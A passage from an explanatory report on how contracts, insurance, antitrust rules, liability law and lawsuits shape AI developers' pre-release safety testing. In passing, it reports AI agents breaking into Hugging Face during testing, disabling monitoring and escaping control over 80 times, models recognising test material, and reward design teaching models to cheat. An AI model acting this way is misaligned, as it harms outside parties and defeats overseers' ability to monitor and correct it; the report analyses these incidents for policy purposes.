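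> 4. If the Supplier changes the model or its safeguards after the tests, the tester will repeat the affected tests before release. For an urgent repair after release, the tester will repeat them within 10 working days.
> 5. The Supplier will report any serious incident, as defined in Schedule B and including any during testing, within 72 hours of learning of it.
> 6. If the Supplier breaches paragraphs 1 to 4, the Customer owes no fees for the New Model and may end this agreement without penalty.

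The word "anyone" in paragraph 1 matters most to the public. If the paragraph covered only delivery to this customer, the supplier could launch on schedule, sell to everyone else, and supply this customer three weeks later. The fifteen working days match the three weeks in the worked example. The contract should also define an independent tester as one whose pay doesn't depend on the findings.

Paragraph 2 lets the customer describe its own use, such as an agent that handles insurance claims for hours at a time. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that newer models can recognise test material that seemed realistic to older ones, so Schedule A needs regular revision. In one of OpenAI's studies, models that scored better on a test still tended to behave better in real use, so a buyer can use these scores to compare models even when they don't predict how often a model will misbehave.

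The list of unfinished work in paragraph 3 shows whether 15 days were enough. Paragraph 4 covers late repairs that make earlier results less reliable. Paragraph 5 includes testing because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before any customer had the model.

Paragraph 6 gives the supplier a financial reason to obey paragraphs 1 to 4. Without it, a customer who found that the supplier had skipped the tests would have to prove a loss, which is hard if nothing has gone wrong yet.

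The clause sets no pass mark, but a buyer could add one from a public test. A 2% limit on cheating would admit GPT-6.2 Astra and exclude Claude Fable 5.2, based on the Gray Swan figures that TechRadar reported. But suppliers can train their models to do well on a test they know.

### Why buyers rarely ask

Most AI contracts are confidential, so nobody can count the customers who demand such terms. Few probably do, because a company that buys AI is usually in a hurry too and loses something by waiting three weeks for a better model. Some customers want less delay. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), four paying subscribers sued the companies in September 2026 over an alleged agreement to slow development, which they said would make their subscriptions worth less.

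Another problem is that most customers lack bargaining power. One customer with $5 million of business can't change a decision worth $175 million, so each has a reason to save its legal fees and hope that others insist on safety terms. Very large buyers, such as the two clients that supplied about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, are exceptions. A buyer also needs someone who can tell a good test report from a bad one.

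US prosecutors may have given buyers a new reason to ask for test results. On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI (Eslinger, 2026, *Feds Outline Corporate AI Oversight In Prosecutor Memo*). The announcement emphasises independent testing and continuous monitoring (STL.News, 2026, *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk*). It doesn't require contracts to include a testing clause, but a company that bought a model without seeing any test results would find its controls harder to defend.

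Amodei, quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes an easier way to put pressure on AI companies. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He has sometimes seen the same with customers. thezvi suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want the job. Still, a large customer that explains why it went elsewhere may influence a supplier that would never accept the contract clause it wanted.

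### When the buyer wants fewer restrictions

Governments can require testing in their purchase contracts. In 2025 the White House budget office told US agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, and an agency can use its contract to obtain the access and documents it needs.

A government can also use its purchasing power to penalize a company for restricting how its products are used. In July 2025 Anthropic and three other companies signed contracts with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million each. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Anthropic later asked to exclude the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and in March the department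 declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

The courts split over the two designations. In August a judge in California permanently blocked one of them. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the government may reject a supplier's terms but may not use its other powers to punish the supplier for refusing to change them. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (Steptoe, 2026) reports that the court relied on government evidence that Claude had turned down questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The court held that the law did not require bad intent, and that the department could reasonably worry that the model might refuse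 to cooperate during a military operation.

A military buyer can therefore see a refusal as a defect when a hospital would welcome it as a safeguard. The $200 million contract was a small loss for Anthropic, worth little more than one day of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The supply chain risk designation threatened much more. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that government contractors that rely on Claude now face legal risk and disruption, although Anthropic has challenged the ruling. But Harris and Cho mention a surge in public use of Claude after the dispute, though publicity alone might explain it.

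A buyer that pays a company to skip safety tests raises the amount other buyers must offer to have them done. If a government offered the company in the worked example $200 million in profit to skip the three weeks of tests, the contracts that require them would have to be worth more than $375 million to make testing the more profitable choice.

### Insurance

An insurer that has to pay for a failure has a reason to demand tests first. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies that cover losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London. Armilla assesses a tool before insuring it and may refuse cover if the tool does badly.

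Insurance encourages testing if the premium falls when the company tests. In the worked example, the extra tests lower the company's expected loss from $60 million to $20 million. If the premium falls by the same $40 million, the expected gain from testing is the same as without insurance, but managers get a certain saving on this year's bill instead of a small chance of avoiding a disaster. If the premium is the same with or without the tests, insurance is worse for safety than no insurance, because the company no longer gains the $40 million by testing and still bears the full $215 million cost of waiting.

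Even a perfectly priced insurance policy couldn't change the decision, because the insurer can't discount a premium that reflects a $60 million risk by more than $60 million.

Many insurers would rather not cover AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026, and several large insurers asked regulators for permission to use their own exclusions. Insurers have little past data to price from, and a fault in one popular model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. A developer without cover has to pay claims itself, so it still has a financial reason to test. Its customers also have more reason to ask for an indemnity, though the developer may be unable to insure that promise.

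### Partners, investors and government testers

A business partner can have more influence than any customer. Microsoft and OpenAI required approval from a joint safety board, yet Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without it. Both partners stood to gain from an early launch, so neither had much reason to enforce the rule. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel would check any announcement by OpenAI that it had built artificial general intelligence, because some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether it had. A partnership could use a similar panel to decide whether a model had been through the agreed safety tests.

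Investors can make part of their money conditional on an audited review, but the threat to withhold it has to be credible. Suppose an investor holds back $5 billion until the tests are complete, and the company could borrow that amount at 8% a year. Covering a three-week delay with a 25-day loan would cost the company about $27 million, which is far too little to justify waiting for the tests. Withholding the money permanently would be a much stronger threat, but a less credible one, because it would damage a company the investor has a stake in.

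Government institutes usually work under voluntary agreements. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Such agreements don't give an institute the power to delay a launch, and an institute that criticizes a developer too strongly may lose access to its next model.

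A contract's terms on publication matter as much as its terms on access. METR examined Anthropic's internal research from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Their agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the report, but METR could say whether Anthropic had removed any and whether the findings depended on it. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report, METR published its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could warn readers that they would have to trust its judgement more than is ideal only because the agreement allowed it to mention the cuts.

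### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

The most ambitious contract would be between developers, since a company loses much less by waiting if its rivals wait too. Six developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee, and that the companies agreed to meet regularly on standards. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* points out that the accord uses "should" throughout and has no deadlines, named auditors or penalties.

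On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and raise those limits as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what a model does. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, they said the pause in September came at a "real competitive cost" and that OpenAI doesn't know whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

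OpenAI suggests measuring progress mainly by perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it had four equally likely choices. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss, and lower is better for both. According to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure on November 22 and also wrote that day that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027.

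The proposal is far from complete as a contract. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that it misses reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from an index that Anthropic uses internally:

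| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also thinks developers could manipulate the number, and that a limit on pretraining would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic also warns that developers could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

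Companies would struggle to compare their perplexity scores. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that the scores depend on the test data and on how each company splits text into pieces, but still considers the measure useful. That seems right, since perplexity can help show how fast one developer is moving. But a contract between rivals needs a number that each can check in the other's model.

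Kaplan would combine several measures instead, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, auditors inside the companies, and a waiting period before a developer uses a new model to build the next one. These would be harder to game, but the companies would have to agree on many more details.

### The competition-law problem

US law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat some agreements, including those whose only purpose is to restrict output, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A promise between rivals to develop AI more slowly could fall into the stricter category. Joint safety research would be much easier to defend if each company still chose its own schedule.

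A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. An engineers' society had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap work would be dangerous, and the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the decision arguably prevents courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition. Most of the experts opposed an antitrust exemption for AI companies but saw value in official guidance.

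Amodei asked the government in September for a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations, while Altman said companies didn't need to wait for one. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption. He thinks they want to keep new competitors out. The Justice Department was more welcoming and offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that companies can probably share technical warnings about weaknesses and attacks, as they already do in cybersecurity, but that agreeing on release dates or the pace of development is much riskier. Companies could still face private lawsuits even if the government issued guidance.

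The subscribers who sued in September make the same distinction. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they object to rivals agreeing to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself. Their evidence consists largely of public statements that the companies' leaders made on the same day. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as something each developer could adopt individually, which is probably safer in law but also lets each developer drop them on its own.

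Compared with both shipping, each company in the worked example gains $5 million if both wait, but $180 million if it ships while the other waits. An agreement to wait would therefore hold only with a penalty of more than $175 million for launching early. Rivals who agreed to such a penalty would give a court strong evidence that they were restricting output. A penalty set by law would avoid this problem.

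Rivals outside the agreement limit it further. Amodei says US companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large that lead had to be and got no clear answer. If no lead is ever large enough, the members will always have a reason to postpone what they promised.

### People outside the contract

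A testing clause may do little for people outside the contract, even when the parties comply with it. A bank's clause protects the bank, but it helps other people whose computers the model might attack only if the tests happen to cover that danger. Those people usually can't enforce the clause or even find out that it exists. In July 2026, no customer had yet bought the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so a clause tied to its sale would not have protected Hugging Face.

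The parties can also drop a clause whenever it suits them both. In the example with $200 million of conditional business, waiting leaves the company $25 million better off than launching early without those customers. Suppose it instead offers them a 5% discount, worth $10 million, to give up the tests. If they accept, the company ships at once and is $190 million better off by the same comparison. The customers save $10 million and take on some extra risk, while everyone outside the contract loses protection worth an expected $400 million. The parties don't need the consent of these outsiders, and what outsiders can recover after an incident depends on liability law.

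## Liability for harm from under-tested models

Liability law determines when accident victims can make someone else pay for the harm. In the worked example, an incident would cost people outside the company $20 billion, and the company ships early because it doesn't expect to pay any of that. If courts would make it pay enough of the $20 billion, the company would wait out of self-interest, even if no customer or regulator asked it to.

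### How much the company would have to pay

The company will choose to wait only if an incident would cost it another $8.75 billion in indemnities or court awards, about 44% of the outside harm.

Victims seldom recover everything they lose. Suppose courts hold the company liable after only one incident in four, because the other victims can't prove their case or never learn which model hurt them. If each award equals the $20 billion harm to outsiders, the company pays an average of $5 billion per incident for that harm, and it still releases the model. To raise the average to $8.75 billion, each award would have to be $35 billion, or 1.75 times the harm.

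Larger awards don't deter the company from shipping early if it can't pay them. Suppose courts always hold it liable, but it can pay at most $5 billion before going bankrupt. If shipping early raises the risk of an incident by two percentage points, it adds only $100 million to the company's expected losses, less than the $215 million cost of waiting. The company therefore ships early, whether the court would award $20 billion or $35 billion.

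| What the company expects after an incident | Its gain from waiting |
|---|---|
| No liability for outside harm | −$175 million |
| Liability one time in four, awards equal to the harm | −$75 million |
| Liability one time in four, awards of 1.75 times the harm | $0 |
| Certain liability for 44% of the harm | $0 |
| Certain liability for all of it, but only $5 billion to pay with | −$115 million |
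| Certain liability for all of it, and enough money to pay | +$225 million |

A $20 billion bill would probably not bankrupt Anthropic, which raised $81 billion from investors in November. The limit matters more for smaller developers, and for catastrophes so large that no company could pay for them.

### What a victim has to prove

Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. In a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a company should take a precaution when it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. The three weeks of tests cost $215 million and prevent an expected $400 million of harm to other people, so by Hand's formula the company is negligent if it ships early. As evidence of negligence, a claimant might show that the company cut its own test plan, overruled its testers or did less testing than its rivals. Such evidence is not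 conclusive, since the original plan may have been more cautious than the law requires.

The claimant must also prove that the missing tests would have prevented the harm. Civil courts generally ask whether that is more likely than not. In the worked example, tests lower the risk of an incident from 3% to 1%. They would prevent two incidents out of three, so a claimant could win. If the tests lowered the risk only to 2%, they would prevent one incident in three, and on those odds every claimant would lose. The tests would still be worth doing, because they would cost $215 million and avoid $220 million of expected harm, including harm to the company.

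Negligence law rewards a company for testing properly, because a company that took reasonable care owes nothing for accidents that happen anyway. If courts enforced this rule perfectly, the company would gain $425 million by waiting, compared with $225 million if it had to pay for every incident however careful it had been.

Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for harm it caused even without proof of carelessness. Courts apply one form of it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. If they applied it to releasing advanced AI models, how long a company tested its model would not affect whether it owed compensation. Evidence of shortened testing could still persuade a jury to add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss to punish the defendant and deter others.

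Sellers of defective products also face strict liability. In California, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits given the safer designs that were feasible. A product can also be defective because it lacks a proper warning. Brief testing is not itself a defect, since the amount of testing does not determine whether a model is safe. But it helps a claimant show that the company could have discovered a risk and warned people. A safer later version, such as OpenAI's October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model, may help show that a better design was possible.

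Whether a chatbot is a product is still in dispute. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in court, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), and product liability traditionally doesn't cover services. The main precedent is a Florida case against Character Technologies, another chatbot company. According to National Law Review, the judge's ruling treated the chatbot as a product, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question stayed open. The ruling came early in the case, which settled before the court reached the merits, so it gives other courts only limited guidance.

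Under California law, a public nuisance affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. A government usually brings the claim and asks a judge to order the defendant to stop or to repair the damage. Evidence of shortened testing can show that a company knowingly exposed the public to a risk that its work didn't justify. Courts disagree about how far nuisance law reaches. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court rejected its use against an opioid maker. In January 2026, a California appeals court declined to review a decision that let a claim over a lawful product go ahead, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *People of the State of California v. PepsiCo, Inc*. The Chamber, a business lobby, had urged the court to review it.

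Many state lawsuits also use consumer-protection law, which forbids misleading claims. If a state can prove that a company promised rigorous tests and didn't carry them out, the state may not have to prove that better tests would have prevented any particular injury.

| Theory | What shortened testing helps to prove | What the claimant still has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company took too little care | Proper tests would have prevented the harm |
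| Strict liability for a dangerous activity | Nothing essential, though it may lead to punitive damages | The activity is abnormally dangerous and caused the harm |
| Product defect | The company could have found the risk | The design or missing warning was defective and caused the harm |
| Public nuisance | The company took an unreasonable risk | The conduct threatens a right that the whole public shares |
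| Misleading claims | The company's promises about testing were false | The promises were likely to mislead people |

### Weil's case for punitive damages and insurance

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, covers harm too large for anyone to pay for. After a large enough catastrophe, the developer would be bankrupt and the courts might not be working. A developer that knows this has no financial reason, beyond protecting its own assets, to prevent the worst outcomes.

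Weil's main proposal is to make developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. When a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, he would have courts add punitive damages that reflect the catastrophe the developer risked. He would drop the usual US requirement that the developer's conduct be malicious or reckless. He would also treat training and deploying the most advanced models as abnormally dangerous activities.

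The worked example shows why the smaller cases matter. Suppose the three weeks of tests at the company that can pay only $5 billion also lower the chance of a smaller incident, costing other people $100 million, from 30% to 10%. The tests now save the company an expected $120 million across both kinds of incident, which is still $95 million too little. Punitive damages of $475 million after each smaller incident would make up the difference. That is less than five times the harm, and the company could afford it.

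Punitive damages would have to reach $1.7 billion, or 17 times the actual harm, to charge the company for all the harm it couldn't pay for after a large incident. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times the harm or more would be constitutional. In 2007 it added that juries may not punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case, though they may consider the risk to others when judging how bad the conduct was. Weil's method might therefore change some decisions under current law, but charging companies in full would probably require new legislation or a change in the courts' approach. The method would also require an estimate of the cost and probability of a catastrophe that never happened.

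Weil also supports compulsory insurance. If the law required the same company to insure the remaining $17 billion of the large incident, a premium that matched the risk would be $510 million without the tests and $170 million with them. The tests would then save the company $340 million in premiums and $100 million in its own losses, so it would delay release to run them. Voluntary insurance could not achieve this, because a company has no reason to buy cover for claims it could never pay.

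Insurance is hard to find because few insurers want AI risks even now. One possible model is American nuclear power, where each operator has to buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident at any plant. Together these provide roughly $16 billion. A similar pool for AI would give developers a reason to care about their rivals' testing, since each would pay for the others' accidents. But US law also limits the nuclear industry's total liability, so the cost of a catastrophe beyond that limit would again fall largely on the victims or the government.

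### Too much caution, too little proof and missing records

A developer that pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit may wait too long. Suppose users of the model in the worked example would lose $300 million while they waited. Waiting would then leave society as a whole $75 million worse off, but a fully liable company would still gain $225 million. Punitive damages would strengthen this bias toward waiting. But liability alone would not keep a company testing forever, because even a fully liable company would refuse a second delay that cost far more than the harm it prevented.

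Liability can also be too weak because causation is hard to prove. Mondaq explains that companies that lose their claims to immunity can still rely on the traditional limits of duty, injury and causation. A woman who sued OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. In Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replies that it could not have known what he planned. Some courts also exclude certain kinds of harm. In December 2025, a federal judge dismissed gambling addiction claims against DraftKings, a betting company, because New York law requires a physical injury for a product liability claim. These rules make it harder for liability to reach 44% of the outside harm.

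A third problem is that written records become evidence. According to National Law Review, plaintiffs will probably demand internal safety evaluations, red-teaming records and messages about product plans, and documented, repeated testing will help a company's defence. That is true when the results are good and the company acted on them. When a tester warns of a danger and managers ship anyway, the warning may be the most damaging document in the case. A cautious lawyer might therefore tell staff to discuss dangers by telephone, which would leave the next manager unaware of the risk.

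Courts can penalise a company for destroying evidence, but they can do much less if it never ran a test or wrote down a warning. Strict liability gives companies less reason to avoid creating records of risks, because they owe compensation whether or not they knew of the danger. Punitive damages restore that reason if they depend on what the company knew. Weil's version of punitive damages, which doesn't require malice or recklessness, would reduce this problem but not remove it, because a court would still look for evidence of how large a risk the company took.

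### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son. Their current complaint, Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, lists seven claims, including strict liability and negligence, each for both defective design and failure to warn.

The family alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that Altman moved the launch to May 13 after learning that Google would present a new Gemini model on May 14. According to the family, OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to meet that date, and Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming.

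The one-week figure comes from press reports and matches what a member of OpenAI's preparedness team told the Washington Post. The complaint cites no source for the claim that Altman overruled the staff, so the family will need documents or witnesses to prove it. OpenAI has denied cutting corners.

Causation is harder to prove, because the hurried tests covered catastrophic abilities, not dangers to one vulnerable user. In response, the family argues that OpenAI tested the model with single questions even though it had designed it for long conversations. The family also alleges that the rush cut short work on the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how ChatGPT should behave. The rules required the model to refuse requests about self-harm but also to assume that users meant well, which the family says was contradictory. If the family can prove that haste caused the contradiction, it will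 have linked the schedule to the product's design, which a shorter test period alone doesn't do.

The complaint also names ten unidentified employees and ten unidentified investors as defendants and accuses the investors of pressing for an early launch. Such claims could affect decisions even when a company can afford to pay, because managers and investors would have their own money at risk.

In a court filing, OpenAI denied responsibility for a teenager's suicide and blamed his misuse of the platform (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). This is mainly an argument about causation. If a court accepts it, his family could lose its claims even after proving that the tests were too short.

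On February 3, 2026, a judge ordered the Raine suit coordinated with similar ones in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). National Law Review counts twelve coordinated cases. Coordination lets one judge manage the shared questions but does not determine who is right. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, from December 1, describes families who are still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

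### Florida's request to stop development

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026. The state's ten counts include negligence, gross negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. Like the Raines, Florida alleges that OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's safety evaluation into one week to beat Google.

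OpenAI moved the case to a federal court in July, arguing that one count depended on a federal law about children's privacy. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reported in September that the federal judge had returned it. The ruling decided only which court would hear the claims.

On September 28 Florida asked for a temporary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues. It would forbid OpenAI to develop any AI model without independent safeguards and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). It would also stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and from misrepresenting how safe it is. OpenAI answered that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would work with states on industry-wide standards. The court had not ruled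 on the request when FOX 13 published *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*.

An injunction would let a court decide whether to delay a model, whereas damages leave the company to decide whether a delay is worth its cost. A judge would need strong evidence of danger to justify such a broad order before a trial, and would also have to specify who could approve a model and by what standard.

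### The eight states' lawsuits

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. They coordinated their complaints and use the same lawyers, but each sued in its own state court (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). OpenAI could therefore win in one state and lose in another on nearly identical facts.

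The states mainly accuse OpenAI of promising safety that it didn't deliver. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states allege OpenAI rushed from one release to the next without enough safety testing, despite whistleblowers' warnings. They cite its unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research as evidence that its image was false. Iowa adds a separate count, about the testing of autonomous agents, that concerns people who may never have used ChatGPT.

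The states also claim that OpenAI has created a public nuisance. They want civil penalties, damages, OpenAI's profits from young users who were harmed, and changes to ChatGPT. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), one demand would restrict work on models that can improve themselves unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. There is no agreed test for this, so the demand could amount to a ban on that work.

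In Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that no system is perfect, and that the company had introduced protections for different ages and would keep improving them. The states have not yet proved their allegations in court.

In a similar case, New Mexico won a $375 million penalty against Meta, for 75,000 violations at $5,000 each, and another $567 million to repair the nuisance. If the eight states, Florida and California each won that much in total from OpenAI, it would owe about $9.4 billion, slightly more than the $8.75 billion that would change the decision in the worked example. But a penalty for each misleading statement or affected child doesn't necessarily rise with the harm a model does, so a company may become more careful about its advertising before it starts testing for longer.

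### California and the July break-in

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, 2026, argues that the break-in at Hugging Face was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous, and to do so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, missed earlier signs that agents had escaped, and told the public that it had strict controls. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

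OpenAI itself reported the figure of 80, which covers different kinds of cases. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that these are not 80 confirmed attacks on outsiders.

California is suing OpenAI for unfair competition, which includes misleading statements, and for public nuisance. It wants a court to change how OpenAI works, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The total would depend heavily on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counted once against the two named defendants, the penalties would be at most $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If each Californian who saw a misleading promise counted, they could reach billions. An order to change OpenAI's practices may matter more than penalties of either size.

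In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general.

Similar incidents at rival companies are relevant because courts judge reasonable care partly by what others in the industry do. They are not a complete defence, since a whole industry can be careless. OpenAI's finding that monitors would have caught the July agents sooner is more of a problem for the company. But that finding concerned an improved version of the monitors, and the state would still have to show that OpenAI should have used the ones available at the time.

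The complaint also shows how a company's own records can be used against it. It cites OpenAI's disclosures that agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise, yet it accuses the company of revealing too little. OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably conclude that each honest report gives the next plaintiff more material. A court could reduce this risk by imposing a smaller penalty on a company that disclosed problems fully and promptly. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a nuisance.

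### The European directives

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and lists software, including AI systems, as a product, which settles most of the argument over whether software is a product or a service. Liability is strict. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

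A claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to make the manufacturer disclose relevant evidence, which could include test records. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A company that kept no useful records would have trouble rebutting either presumption.

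A manufacturer can escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time would not have let anyone discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence. The company's own ignorance is not enough, so a company that skipped three weeks of ordinary testing could hardly rely on the defence if that testing would have revealed the fault.

Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects caused by updates under their control. They could therefore be liable if an update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users led to a medically recognised psychological injury. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the old rules apply to its original version, though a substantial later change could bring it under the new ones.

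Only individuals can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for property or data they use only for work. A company like Hugging Face could not use the directive to recover the cost of a break-in. Suppose 60% of the outside harm in the worked example fell on businesses. Even if every other victim were fully compensated, the company in the example would pay $8 billion, just under the $8.75 billion that would persuade it to wait.

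The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault, including claims by businesses. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some cases, that a company's breach of duty had caused an AI system's harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses harmed by another company's AI agent must therefore rely on national negligence law, which differs from country to country.

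### Bills in the United States

American lawmakers have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. The bill would defeat OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. Claimants would still have to prove what caused their injuries.

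Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from many lawsuits over mistakes that professionals such as doctors and lawyers make while using AI. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, and the protection would not cover recklessness. Publishing a card is a weak condition, because a developer could meet it by honestly reporting three days of tests. Requiring an independent test of the final version would give developers a much better reason to delay release until testing is done.

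Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its two-year term ends on January 3, 2027. At the state level, a 2025 Rhode Island bill proposed an idea close to Weil's, strict liability for some injuries that AI systems cause to people who weren't using them. California's SB 813, from the same year, proposed a legal defence for developers whose models a private body had certified.

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. They can still contest foreseeability and causation. If a developer's agents break into someone else's computers during a test, the dispute is then about what the developer knew about the risk and what it did to control it.

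## Laws that require review before release

Liability affects a launch only if managers expect the company to pay for harm later. A law can require certain work before launch regardless of what managers expect. Some laws require a developer to publish its safety framework and a report on each model, others also require an independent audit, and the strictest make the developer wait for official approval. The cost of each type of law depends mostly on how much time it adds before launch.

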